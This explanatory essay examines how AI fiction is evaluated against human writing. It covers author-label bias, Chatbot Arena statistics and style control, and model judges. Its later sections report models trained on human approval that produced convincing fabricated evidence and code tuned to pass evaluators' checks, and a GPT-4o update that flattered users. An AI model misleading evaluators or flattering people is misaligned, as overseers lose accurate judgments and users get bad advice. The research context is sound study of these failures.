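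### The Villanova stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, tested short stories instead of imitated excerpts. This is the study of 1,682 readers that LiFO reported, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. It used three human stories and three by ChatGPT, with author labels that were sometimes false. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

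The large number of readers makes this a good measurement of those six stories, but a much weaker one of AI stories in general, because only three were by AI. If AI and human stories were equally good on average and a researcher picked three of each at random, all three AI stories would outrank all three human ones one time in 20. A study would need more stories to reduce that probability, however many readers it had.

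Weisberg suggested that readers preferred the ChatGPT stories because they were easier to read and digest, which fits the reasons general readers gave in the MFA study. Researchers could test this by rewriting the human stories in simpler sentences, without changing the plots, and checking whether the gap closed. If it did, the ratings would be a poor guide to fiction that is good partly because it is demanding. Ease is a merit that many readers reasonably want, but a model's stories could keep getting easier to read without ever approaching the work of the best human novelists.

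People can prefer one kind of writing to another without knowing which is the AI's, so readers' failure to identify the AI's story doesn't show that the stories were equally good. Readers in the main experiment did rate the two kinds of story differently. Readers can also recognise a chatbot's habits without thinking the prose any worse.

### What an author label does

The Villanova readers gave higher ratings to stories when they believed a person had written them. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured a similar effect in people and language models.

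Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a French book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of these styles, they gave GPT-4 a plain version of the incident and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared GPT-4's versions with Queneau's, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and chose the version that better fitted the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

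| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same in every row, so swapping the labels alone moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models favoured the human label, even when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect. Using a model as the judge therefore wouldn't protect against this bias unless the labels were hidden from it too.

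People's preference for GPT-4's versions disappeared when the texts were correctly labelled. So a labelled comparison can end in a tie even when blind readers prefer one side.

Here the human writer, Queneau, was a celebrated author, and blind readers slightly preferred the machine's versions when judging which fitted a style. Haverals and Martin say they weren't asking which was better. A literal version might fit the label "science fiction" more closely than a playful one. Queneau was also writing for readers of the whole book, who could enjoy the contrast between one exercise and the next.

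The preference for human labels seems robust. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, readers gave lower ratings to poems and stories labelled as AI-written, whatever the style, tone or subject. The label's effect on behaviour is less clear. Martin Abel, of Bowdoin College, also found lower ratings for a story labelled as AI-written, but readers spent as long on it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. Some people may enjoy the story just as much but lower their ratings to express a view about AI.

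The claim that an AI writes better than any human is usually about the words on the page, and a reader who knows the author can't easily judge those alone. The authorship label may still be a legitimate part of how readers judge literature. A memoir loses something if nobody lived through the events, and Haverals and Martin cite a tradition of literary theory in which meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote a text.

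Hiding the labels doesn't help if readers can guess them. In the MFA study, Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers liked a prompted excerpt less when Pangram rated it as more machine-like. They may have disliked clichés and similar features for their own sake, or they may have recognised a chatbot's writing and marked it down for that. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured three stylistic features, of which clichés mattered most, and together these accounted for only about a quarter of the link between Pangram's ratings and readers' preferences.

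Recognizing AI writing probably doesn't fully explain the MFA readers' low opinion of the prompted excerpts. GPT-4 did about 7.5 points worse among Haverals and Martin's participants when the texts were correctly labeled, whereas the MFA readers and general readers were 30 points apart. Writers may resent AI more than other people do, and one said after the MFA experiment that "you want to always be picking the person". The comparison with fine-tuned excerpts is more trustworthy in this respect, because the MFA readers had fewer signs of AI authorship and still picked the AI by a small margin.

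### A disputed prize

Literary prizes have experienced judges, complete stories and a large field of human competitors, but one difficulty with using them as a test is knowing whether AI wrote an entry. Digital Trends reported that readers online accused three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI-generated. An AI-detection tool supported the accusation, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

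Nobody has established whether the accusation was correct, so the result isn't evidence that AI stories beat human ones in front of human judges, or that the accusers mistook good human writing for a machine's. A detector that found no AI text wouldn't settle who wrote the stories, since Pangram missed 29 of the 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models in the MFA study. Even proof that an AI wrote a winning story would show only that it beat that year's entrants, who may not have included the best living writers.

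## Chatbot Arena: how many votes a small difference needs

Prize juries and panels of MFA writers are small, but Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, has collected about 1.5 million votes on creative writing. Whether that is enough to detect a very slight superiority depends on how slight it is and how many of the voters can see it.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to the site types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can keep talking to both before voting for the one that seems better or pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* (the site has dropped "Chatbot" from its name) says that votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. This protects the ranking from the kind of label effect Haverals and Martin measured.

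*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first nine months, when about 90,000 people cast 243,000 votes. The average answer was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so most voters were comparing short pieces.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which examiners also use for comparative judgement. The model assumes that the odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents. In the early data, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 68% of the time, which is odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older version beat Mixtral 59% of the time, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, which predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mixtral 75% of the time, and it did. The same calculation with Gemini Pro in place of Mixtral predicts 77%, but the actual figure was 71%. No set of ratings fits every pair exactly, so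 the published ratings are a compromise.

Arena's scale resembles the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A is *d* points above model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in creative writing, with 1,525 points. Gemini 4 Argon was 4 points behind, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were both 7 points behind. By the formula, a 4-point lead means winning 50.6% of contests. Two days earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 had led by 9 points.

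The ranking separates good models from bad ones very well. In March 2026, the top model was 555 points above the bottom one, enough to win 96% of the time. The order at the top was much less certain. The leader, an Anthropic model, had a rating of 1,487 ± 18, based on 1,144 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model. It calculates a model's worst possible rank by comparing the lowest rating within that model's margin of error with the highest rating within each rival's. The March leader could have been as low as eighth. The model in ninth place, from OpenAI, had only 694 votes and could have been anywhere from first to 29th.

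Uneven vote counts may also make the rankings less accurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could look stronger than it was. In March, the tenth-placed model had more than 11 times as many votes as the leader.

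Arena's "creative writing" category is also broad. A language model sorts the requests, and Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists jokes, explanations of memes and sarcastic thank-you emails in the category, as well as stories and poems. When Arena introduced the category in 2024, a second, more careful model classified a third of the requests that Arena's classifier had labelled creative as not creative. A high rating therefore shows that a model pleases people across a mixture of light tasks, only some of which are fiction.

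Human writers don't compete in Chatbot Arena, so the top model is only the best of the models. A test of the comparative sense of superhuman would need excellent authors to answer the same requests anonymously. An author who took a week over a story would be easy to spot, unless the site delayed the models' answers too. Even if Arena solved this problem, it would need enough votes to show that a model was slightly better than the authors.

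### The number of votes

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many votes it takes to detect a preference of a given size. It leaves out ties and measures the size by the preference margin δ.

If voters are evenly split, the win rate over *n* votes will still miss 50% by luck, typically by about 0.5/√*n*. (This is the standard error.) Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from an even split, because luck alone produces that only 5% of the time. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, though, the observed margin would fall short in about half of all experiments. To succeed in 90% of them, which statisticians call 90% power, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors larger. So δ must be at least 3.24 × 0.5/√*n*, which gives

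n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. In Lee's example, a model that wins 56% of its contests has a δ of 0.06 and needs about 731 votes against its opponent. Lee says a pair of models in the Arena usually gets 500 votes or fewer.

Applied to the November ranking, the rule gives these figures:

| Claude Fable 5.2 against | Lead in points | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
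| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd place | 4 | 50.6% | 79,000 |
| 4th place | 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| 5th place | 21 | 53.0% | 2,900 |
| 15th place | 43 | 56.2% | 690 |

The last column counts votes in direct contests between the two models. Arena can also compare them through their results against other models, but this takes more votes. Confirming a 4-point lead this way would take about 160,000 votes per model.

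Lee also found that six of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, though six pairs are too few for the percentage to be precise. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin across all 34 was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect. Lee thinks the margins were this large partly because pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes.

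Near-ties are probably much more common among the best models. The top 15 in November were within 43 points of each other, so the margin between any two should be well under 0.10. Testing a claim of superhuman writing would involve comparisons this close, unless the model were so much better than the best authors that most voters noticed.

More votes do at least remove luck, including the luck that comes from picking the highest scorer out of several models. The *FAQ* explains that companies test unreleased models in the Arena under codenames. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 18 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 14 points too high, which is more than three times Claude Fable 5.2's lead. Votes cast after the release would gradually bring the rating down.

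### Why an inconclusive vote doesn't show equality

Suppose a model's true win rate against a human author is 56%, but the experimenter collects only 200 votes. The result will be significant in about 40% of such experiments. In the rest, a careless experimenter will report that the model writes as well as the author. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered. A pilot of 30 to 100 votes can give a rough idea of the margin before anyone pays for the full experiment.

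Before researchers can produce evidence that two writers are nearly equal, they have to decide how small a difference counts as nearly equal. If 400 voters split 200–200, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 45% to 55%, which excludes a win rate of 60% but includes one of 54%. Narrowing the interval to between 49% and 51% would take about 9,600 votes.

Even then, the votes may have split evenly only because the voters can't tell which text is better. Lee's rule can't be used to check this, because it takes δ as given, and δ depends on the voters as well as the texts.

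Meta saw an early sign of this difficulty while training Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023. Annotators compared pairs of answers and rated the one they chose as "significantly better," "better," "slightly better," or "negligibly better or unsure." Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to produce the answers as training went on. As the model improved, annotators rated a growing share of the comparisons "negligibly better or unsure."

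One explanation is that the answers really were getting closer in quality. Both came from versions of the same model, and two good answers to a simple question may differ little. Another is that differences remained but had become too subtle for the annotators to notice. We can't tell which is right from Meta's record, because it consists of the annotators' own opinions. Using more annotators of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the share of near-ties, but wouldn't have explained it.

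### Voters who cannot see the difference

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose one text is better than another, and a share *f* of the voters can see it. Those voters choose the better text 80% of the time, since even good readers slip. Everyone else guesses. The better text's win rate is then

0.8f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 + 0.3f

so δ is 0.3*f*, and Lee's rule gives the votes needed.

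| Share who see the difference (f) | Win rate | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 731 |
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 73,000 |

The texts are the same in every row. If only one voter in 50 can appreciate the better text, an experimenter needs about 2,500 times as many votes as with a panel where everyone can.

The 50.6% in the last row is also the win rate implied by Claude Fable 5.2's lead in November. It could mean that all voters slightly prefer its writing, or that 2% of them see a large difference while the rest guess, which would be a very different achievement.

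So far, more votes eventually give the right answer, because people who guess at random cancel one another out. But voters who can't see what makes a text better may still have preferences. They might find the better text a little harder to read, for instance. Suppose they choose it 48% of the time instead of 50%, and that 5% of voters see its merits. Its win rate is then

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.496

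The better text loses, although a small poll would probably be inconclusive. About 164,000 votes would give a 90% chance of a significant result, which would almost certainly favour the worse text. More votes would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer. With these numbers, the better text wins only if more than 6.25% of voters can see that it is better. A two-point bias among the other voters is small compared with the 30-point gap between general readers and trained writers in the MFA study.

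Lee reaches a related conclusion by supposing votes are slightly correlated, as they would be if voters shared a leaning unrelated to quality. A margin of 0.05 normally takes 1,051 votes to detect. If the correlation between any two votes were only 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the shared leaning wouldn't average out. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt in the Arena data, but this check couldn't have detected a leaning that voters bring to every prompt.

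Arena has found and corrected some biases of this sort. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimated both effects and adjusted the ratings, much as it does for length and formatting. It could do this because it knew each answer's position and each model's maker, but nobody can record in the same way which of two stories has a depth that voters missed.

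### How often people agree with themselves

The 80% in the example is an assumption, but there is some evidence about how consistently people choose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment on whether personal information about the user improves a chatbot's answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on that information. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

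If a person has a stable preference but chooses against it 20% of the time, their two choices will match 68% of the time, the same as the observed figure. Both choices follow the preference 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and both go against it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The agreement with the observed figure is partly a coincidence, because the calculation ignores the option to answer "about the same", and with 75 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%.

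People were more consistent when their first preference was strong. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, so people might be less consistent about pairs picked at random.

The experiment used personalised answers, and readers may judge stories more or less consistently than advice about their own lives. Still, tastes rarely change in three days, so much of the inconsistency was probably error. Averaging over more votes can reduce that kind of error.

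### Curated prompts and expert voters

Lee suggests that experimenters who can't collect enough votes should choose their prompts more carefully. In the Arena, visitors ask whatever they like, and a model that wins on one request may lose on the next. MT-Bench is a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit rubrics. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee argues that the smaller variation makes differences between models easier to detect with curated prompts.

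Lee's own figures on margins don't clearly support this. Three of the 15 pairs of models on MT-Bench were near-ties, a slightly larger share than in the Arena. These near-ties were also closer than the Arena's, with a median margin of 0.037, which would take about 1,900 votes to detect. Over all pairs, the median margin was a little smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.285. The two sets of pairs weren't the same, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but curation evidently doesn't get rid of near-ties.

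Experimenters might instead keep a wide range of prompts but concentrate their votes on the kinds that best separate the models. Lee proves that this can't help much when all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, as Lee finds they mostly were in both the Arena and MT-Bench. It can help when the difference between the models shows up in only a few kinds of prompts.

That could well be the case for fiction. A model that is unusually good at construction might gain nothing from a request for a limerick but a lot from a request for a story whose ending changes the meaning of its beginning. Asking for such stories would make the model's skill easier to see, but it would also narrow the claim to stories of that kind, and voters who miss the connection between the ending and the beginning would still be guessing. Better evidence doesn't always help voters decide. On a similar site for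 programming, where voters could run the code, Lee found that 41% of comparisons were near-ties.

Well-chosen expert voters address the problem more directly, because they raise *f*. In the example, a panel on which everybody can see the difference needs 29 votes, while a crowd in which 2% can see it needs 73,000. Chiang and colleagues report that the Arena's crowd agreed well with expert raters, which suggests experts would add little for ordinary chatbot requests. The MFA study gives good reason to think fiction is different, at least when the AI writing has faults that only trained readers mind.

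Arena might try to identify expert voters by how often they agree with one another, since people who can see a real difference should agree more often than people who are guessing. This would take many votes per person, and the early data averaged fewer than three, far too few to tell a perceptive voter from a lucky one. Voters who share an unusual taste would also agree with one another, so someone would still have to decide whose agreement to trust.

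Even on a well-chosen panel, *f* may be zero for some merits. An experimenter could estimate *f* by taking an excellent story, damaging it subtly, and counting how many experts prefer the original. This would show whether they notice faults the experimenter knows how to introduce, but not whether they would notice an improvement no one has yet thought of making.

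## Style and substance in human votes

Voters can also reward things that have little to do with merit. In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked below their reputation. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which estimates how much of a model's rating comes from the length and formatting of its answers.

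### How style control works

The ordinary ranking explains each vote by the ratings of the two models. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γz

where *a* and *b* are the models' ratings, *z* is the difference in length, and γ is how strongly voters favour the longer answer. LMSYS divided the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 words against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. A computer fits the ratings and γ together from all the votes. The new ratings estimate how the models would do if their answers were equally long and had the same formatting.

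Length affected votes most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The largest formatting coefficient was 0.031, for lists. If one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena's scale, the same as the gap between first and 15th place in the November 2026 creative-writing ranking.

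The correction changed several models' ranks, though every vote stayed the same:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks 8th, 10th, 14th or 16th, depending on what LMSYS corrects for. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so when the formula leaves out length, the formatting terms absorb some of its effect. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 without length and 0.031 with it.

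Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later version of style control that also counts emojis and has a language model classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers won 64% of contests against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. After this correction, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell. Arena now publishes its text ranking both with and without style control. In August 2025, it stopped applying style control by default to the ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. A correction that suits ordinary chatbot answers may therefore be wrong for stories.

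### When style is part of the merit

Style control can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure. Emojis and tone could sway voters in 2024, but the first version didn't account for them. In fiction, voters might favor similes or wistful last lines, and any such preference will keep affecting the ratings until someone identifies and measures it.

Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a model that shows its reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Suppose a writer wins 60% of comparisons against a rival with stories that are typically one unit longer. With the length coefficient above, style control would cut the win rate to 54%. We can't tell from the votes alone whether that is a fair correction because readers were simply impressed by length, or whether it takes away credit the writer earned by using the extra pages to develop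 the characters.

This problem is hard to avoid with literature. Removing the long sentences from a David Foster Wallace story would change the story itself, unlike removing the bullet points from tax advice, which would leave the advice intact. The same problem appears on a small scale in Arena's data on tone, where very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Correcting for negativity in those cases would penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

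Readers also want different things from style. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain a conflict in earlier studies using measurable features of the texts and profiles of the readers. Ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare, while critics ranked the stories of the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. If the same feature attracts some readers and repels others, a single coefficient for all voters combines their preferences and may fit neither group.

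### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the experimental version had ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the released model lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

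On 8 April, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, which showed longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the entry experimental and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. When the released version entered the Arena, it ranked below several older models.

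The votes were blind, and the voters presumably did like the answers, but blinding doesn't stop a company from aiming its answers at the voters. It can do this even without customising a model, by testing several variants and keeping the one voters like best, which is a mild form of training on their approval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the Arena before the Llama 4 release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release.

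People noticed the difference quickly because they could use both versions and because emojis are easy to spot. If Meta had tuned the model to voters' taste in sentence rhythm instead, people might never have noticed.

### When the right answer is known

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how far human approval can diverge from quality. The researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model or a similar stand-in for human approval. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could measure both whether the model improved and whether people thought it had.

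In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests. The answer key was a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

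Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena and one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs. The evaluators then judged each model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

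| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

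The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards. The models' errors had become harder to detect. The untrained question-answering model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

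Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on correctness. Its answers did improve, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from this kind of training.

The models were small even for 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact figures. The evaluators also had only three minutes, much too little time to read 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely on the model's argument. A critic with more time might be harder to persuade, but many of the votes that companies train on come from people in a hurry.

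Without the answer key, the table would contain only the changes in approval, and all three would look like progress. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves can be fooled in the same way. Fiction has no answer key, so if training taught a model to end its stories on lines that sound profound but mean little, readers' approval would rise and there would be no second measurement to check it against. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, and it may not have happened, but rising approval can't rule it out.

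Readers can't be wrong to enjoy a story, but when they call it good, they usually mean more than that they enjoyed it, and they sometimes change their minds about whether it is good after rereading it.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users changed their minds in a similar way in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

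OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the experts specifically flagged flattery, which was the actual fault, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Still, their unease was a better guide than the test results. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the results look good.

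The flattery became obvious within days of the full release. People recognise flattery fairly easily once they have seen enough of it, but they could take much longer to tire of a subtle weakness in a model's fiction.

### Rating what one expects

Users' ratings also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models to generate an image, write a persuasive message and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a better model in the same family for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

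Before using the model, people whose description led them to expect a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those led to expect a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. Changes in their opinion of the model were closely related to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but had no detectable relation to the quality of their work.

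That last result needs some caution because the quality scores may have been too noisy to show a modest link between quality and opinion. GPT-5 gave the scores, and they correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other's. Morabito and colleagues say that their findings extend to the votes behind public leaderboards. This seems too strong for the Arena's blind votes, although voters who recognise a model's style may still bring expectations to it. The study applies more directly to cases like Altman's story, which most readers saw alongside his announcement that it had impressed him.

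### Helping raters see more

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques from a model could help raters find flaws they would otherwise miss. They trained the model to imitate critiques written by people, then asked raters to list as many flaws as they could in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Some raters worked without critiques, and others could see eight from the model.

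The raters with help found about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without help, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

These figures alone don't show that the raters judged better, because the model's help might have led them to raise false objections. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw and record what it was. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help, compared with 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries also judged the raters' other objections, and considered 71% of all objections valid with help and 73% without.

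With help, the raters made an average of 0.96 valid objections per summary, up from 0.62. Because they made more objections altogether, the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws they don't put into words, and a critique can't help anyone see those.

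Research on stories has used critiques and guided reflection, but with nothing as reliable as a planted flaw to check them against. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) proposes that models give writers feedback and leave the revising to them. It had people judge the quality of the feedback, which does not solve the problem, because someone who misses a story's main weakness may also approve of feedback that misses it.

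In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) collected 115 readers' immediate and more reflective judgments of AI stories, using a framework that covers novelty, value, resonance and how well a story follows its instructions. Reflection substantially changed the ratings and how much readers agreed. The reflective ratings may be better, because the readers had thought about more of the story. But a list of qualities also influences what readers care about, as an essay rubric does.

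*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives the prompt for a model that critiques short stories and then scores them out of 100, to help train another model. The critic is instructed to dislike clichés and "explicit philosophical musings" but to have no preferences about a story's ideas. A written critique at least lets people see and dispute the basis for a score, which may be a taste that somebody set in a few lines of instructions.

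### Verified or persuaded

Suppose a critic tells a reader that the first and last scenes of a story use the same gesture, but with its meaning reversed in the last. The reader looks back and confirms the pattern, but this doesn't establish that the pattern makes the story better. If she now admires the story more, she may have seen a merit she had missed, or she may have been swayed by a persuasive argument.

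A model's comments on a text can help people judge it or mislead them. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the comments helped raters find real flaws, but in experiments by Wen and colleagues, they led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. Saunders's model had learned to imitate human critiques, and the raters had no time limit. Wen's models had learned to win approval, and the evaluators were hurried. The tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. It would still be sensible to distrust comments from a model trained to make readers agree with it.

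Researchers could test whether commentary helps readers judge a story by writing equally eloquent commentaries for an excellent story and a subtly damaged copy. Suppose 55% of readers prefer the original without commentary. If 75% prefer it after reading both commentaries, the commentaries have helped them tell the two stories apart. If the figure stays at 55% while the ratings of both stories rise, the commentaries have persuaded readers without improving their judgment.

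In a stricter test, readers would learn about a merit from several examples, then try without commentary to pick out which new stories had it. Success would show that they had learned to perceive something that is really in the text. They could still be wrong to value it, just as a person can learn to recognise a forger's brushwork even if it isn't any good.

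## Language models as judges of stories

When a model only comments on writing, a person still makes the final judgment. AI companies and researchers increasingly have a model score the writing instead, which is quicker and cheaper. Haverals and Martin note that model judges' assessments of creative work have come closer to people's, although researchers worry about the models' biases.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge with human readers on 200 short stories. Users of WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post premises for others to write about, had written 100 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other premises posted there.

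The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download, so the experiment is easy to repeat. It had written none of the stories. The judge and 115 human readers scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without being told who had written them. The dimensions included authenticity (the sense of a genuine personal voice), elaboration (richness of detail) and surprise (an unexpected turn in the story). In early trials, when the judge scored all the dimensions at once, its scores tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers had it score each dimension in a separate conversation. They ran this process three times, which produced 6,600 scores.

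| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
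| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
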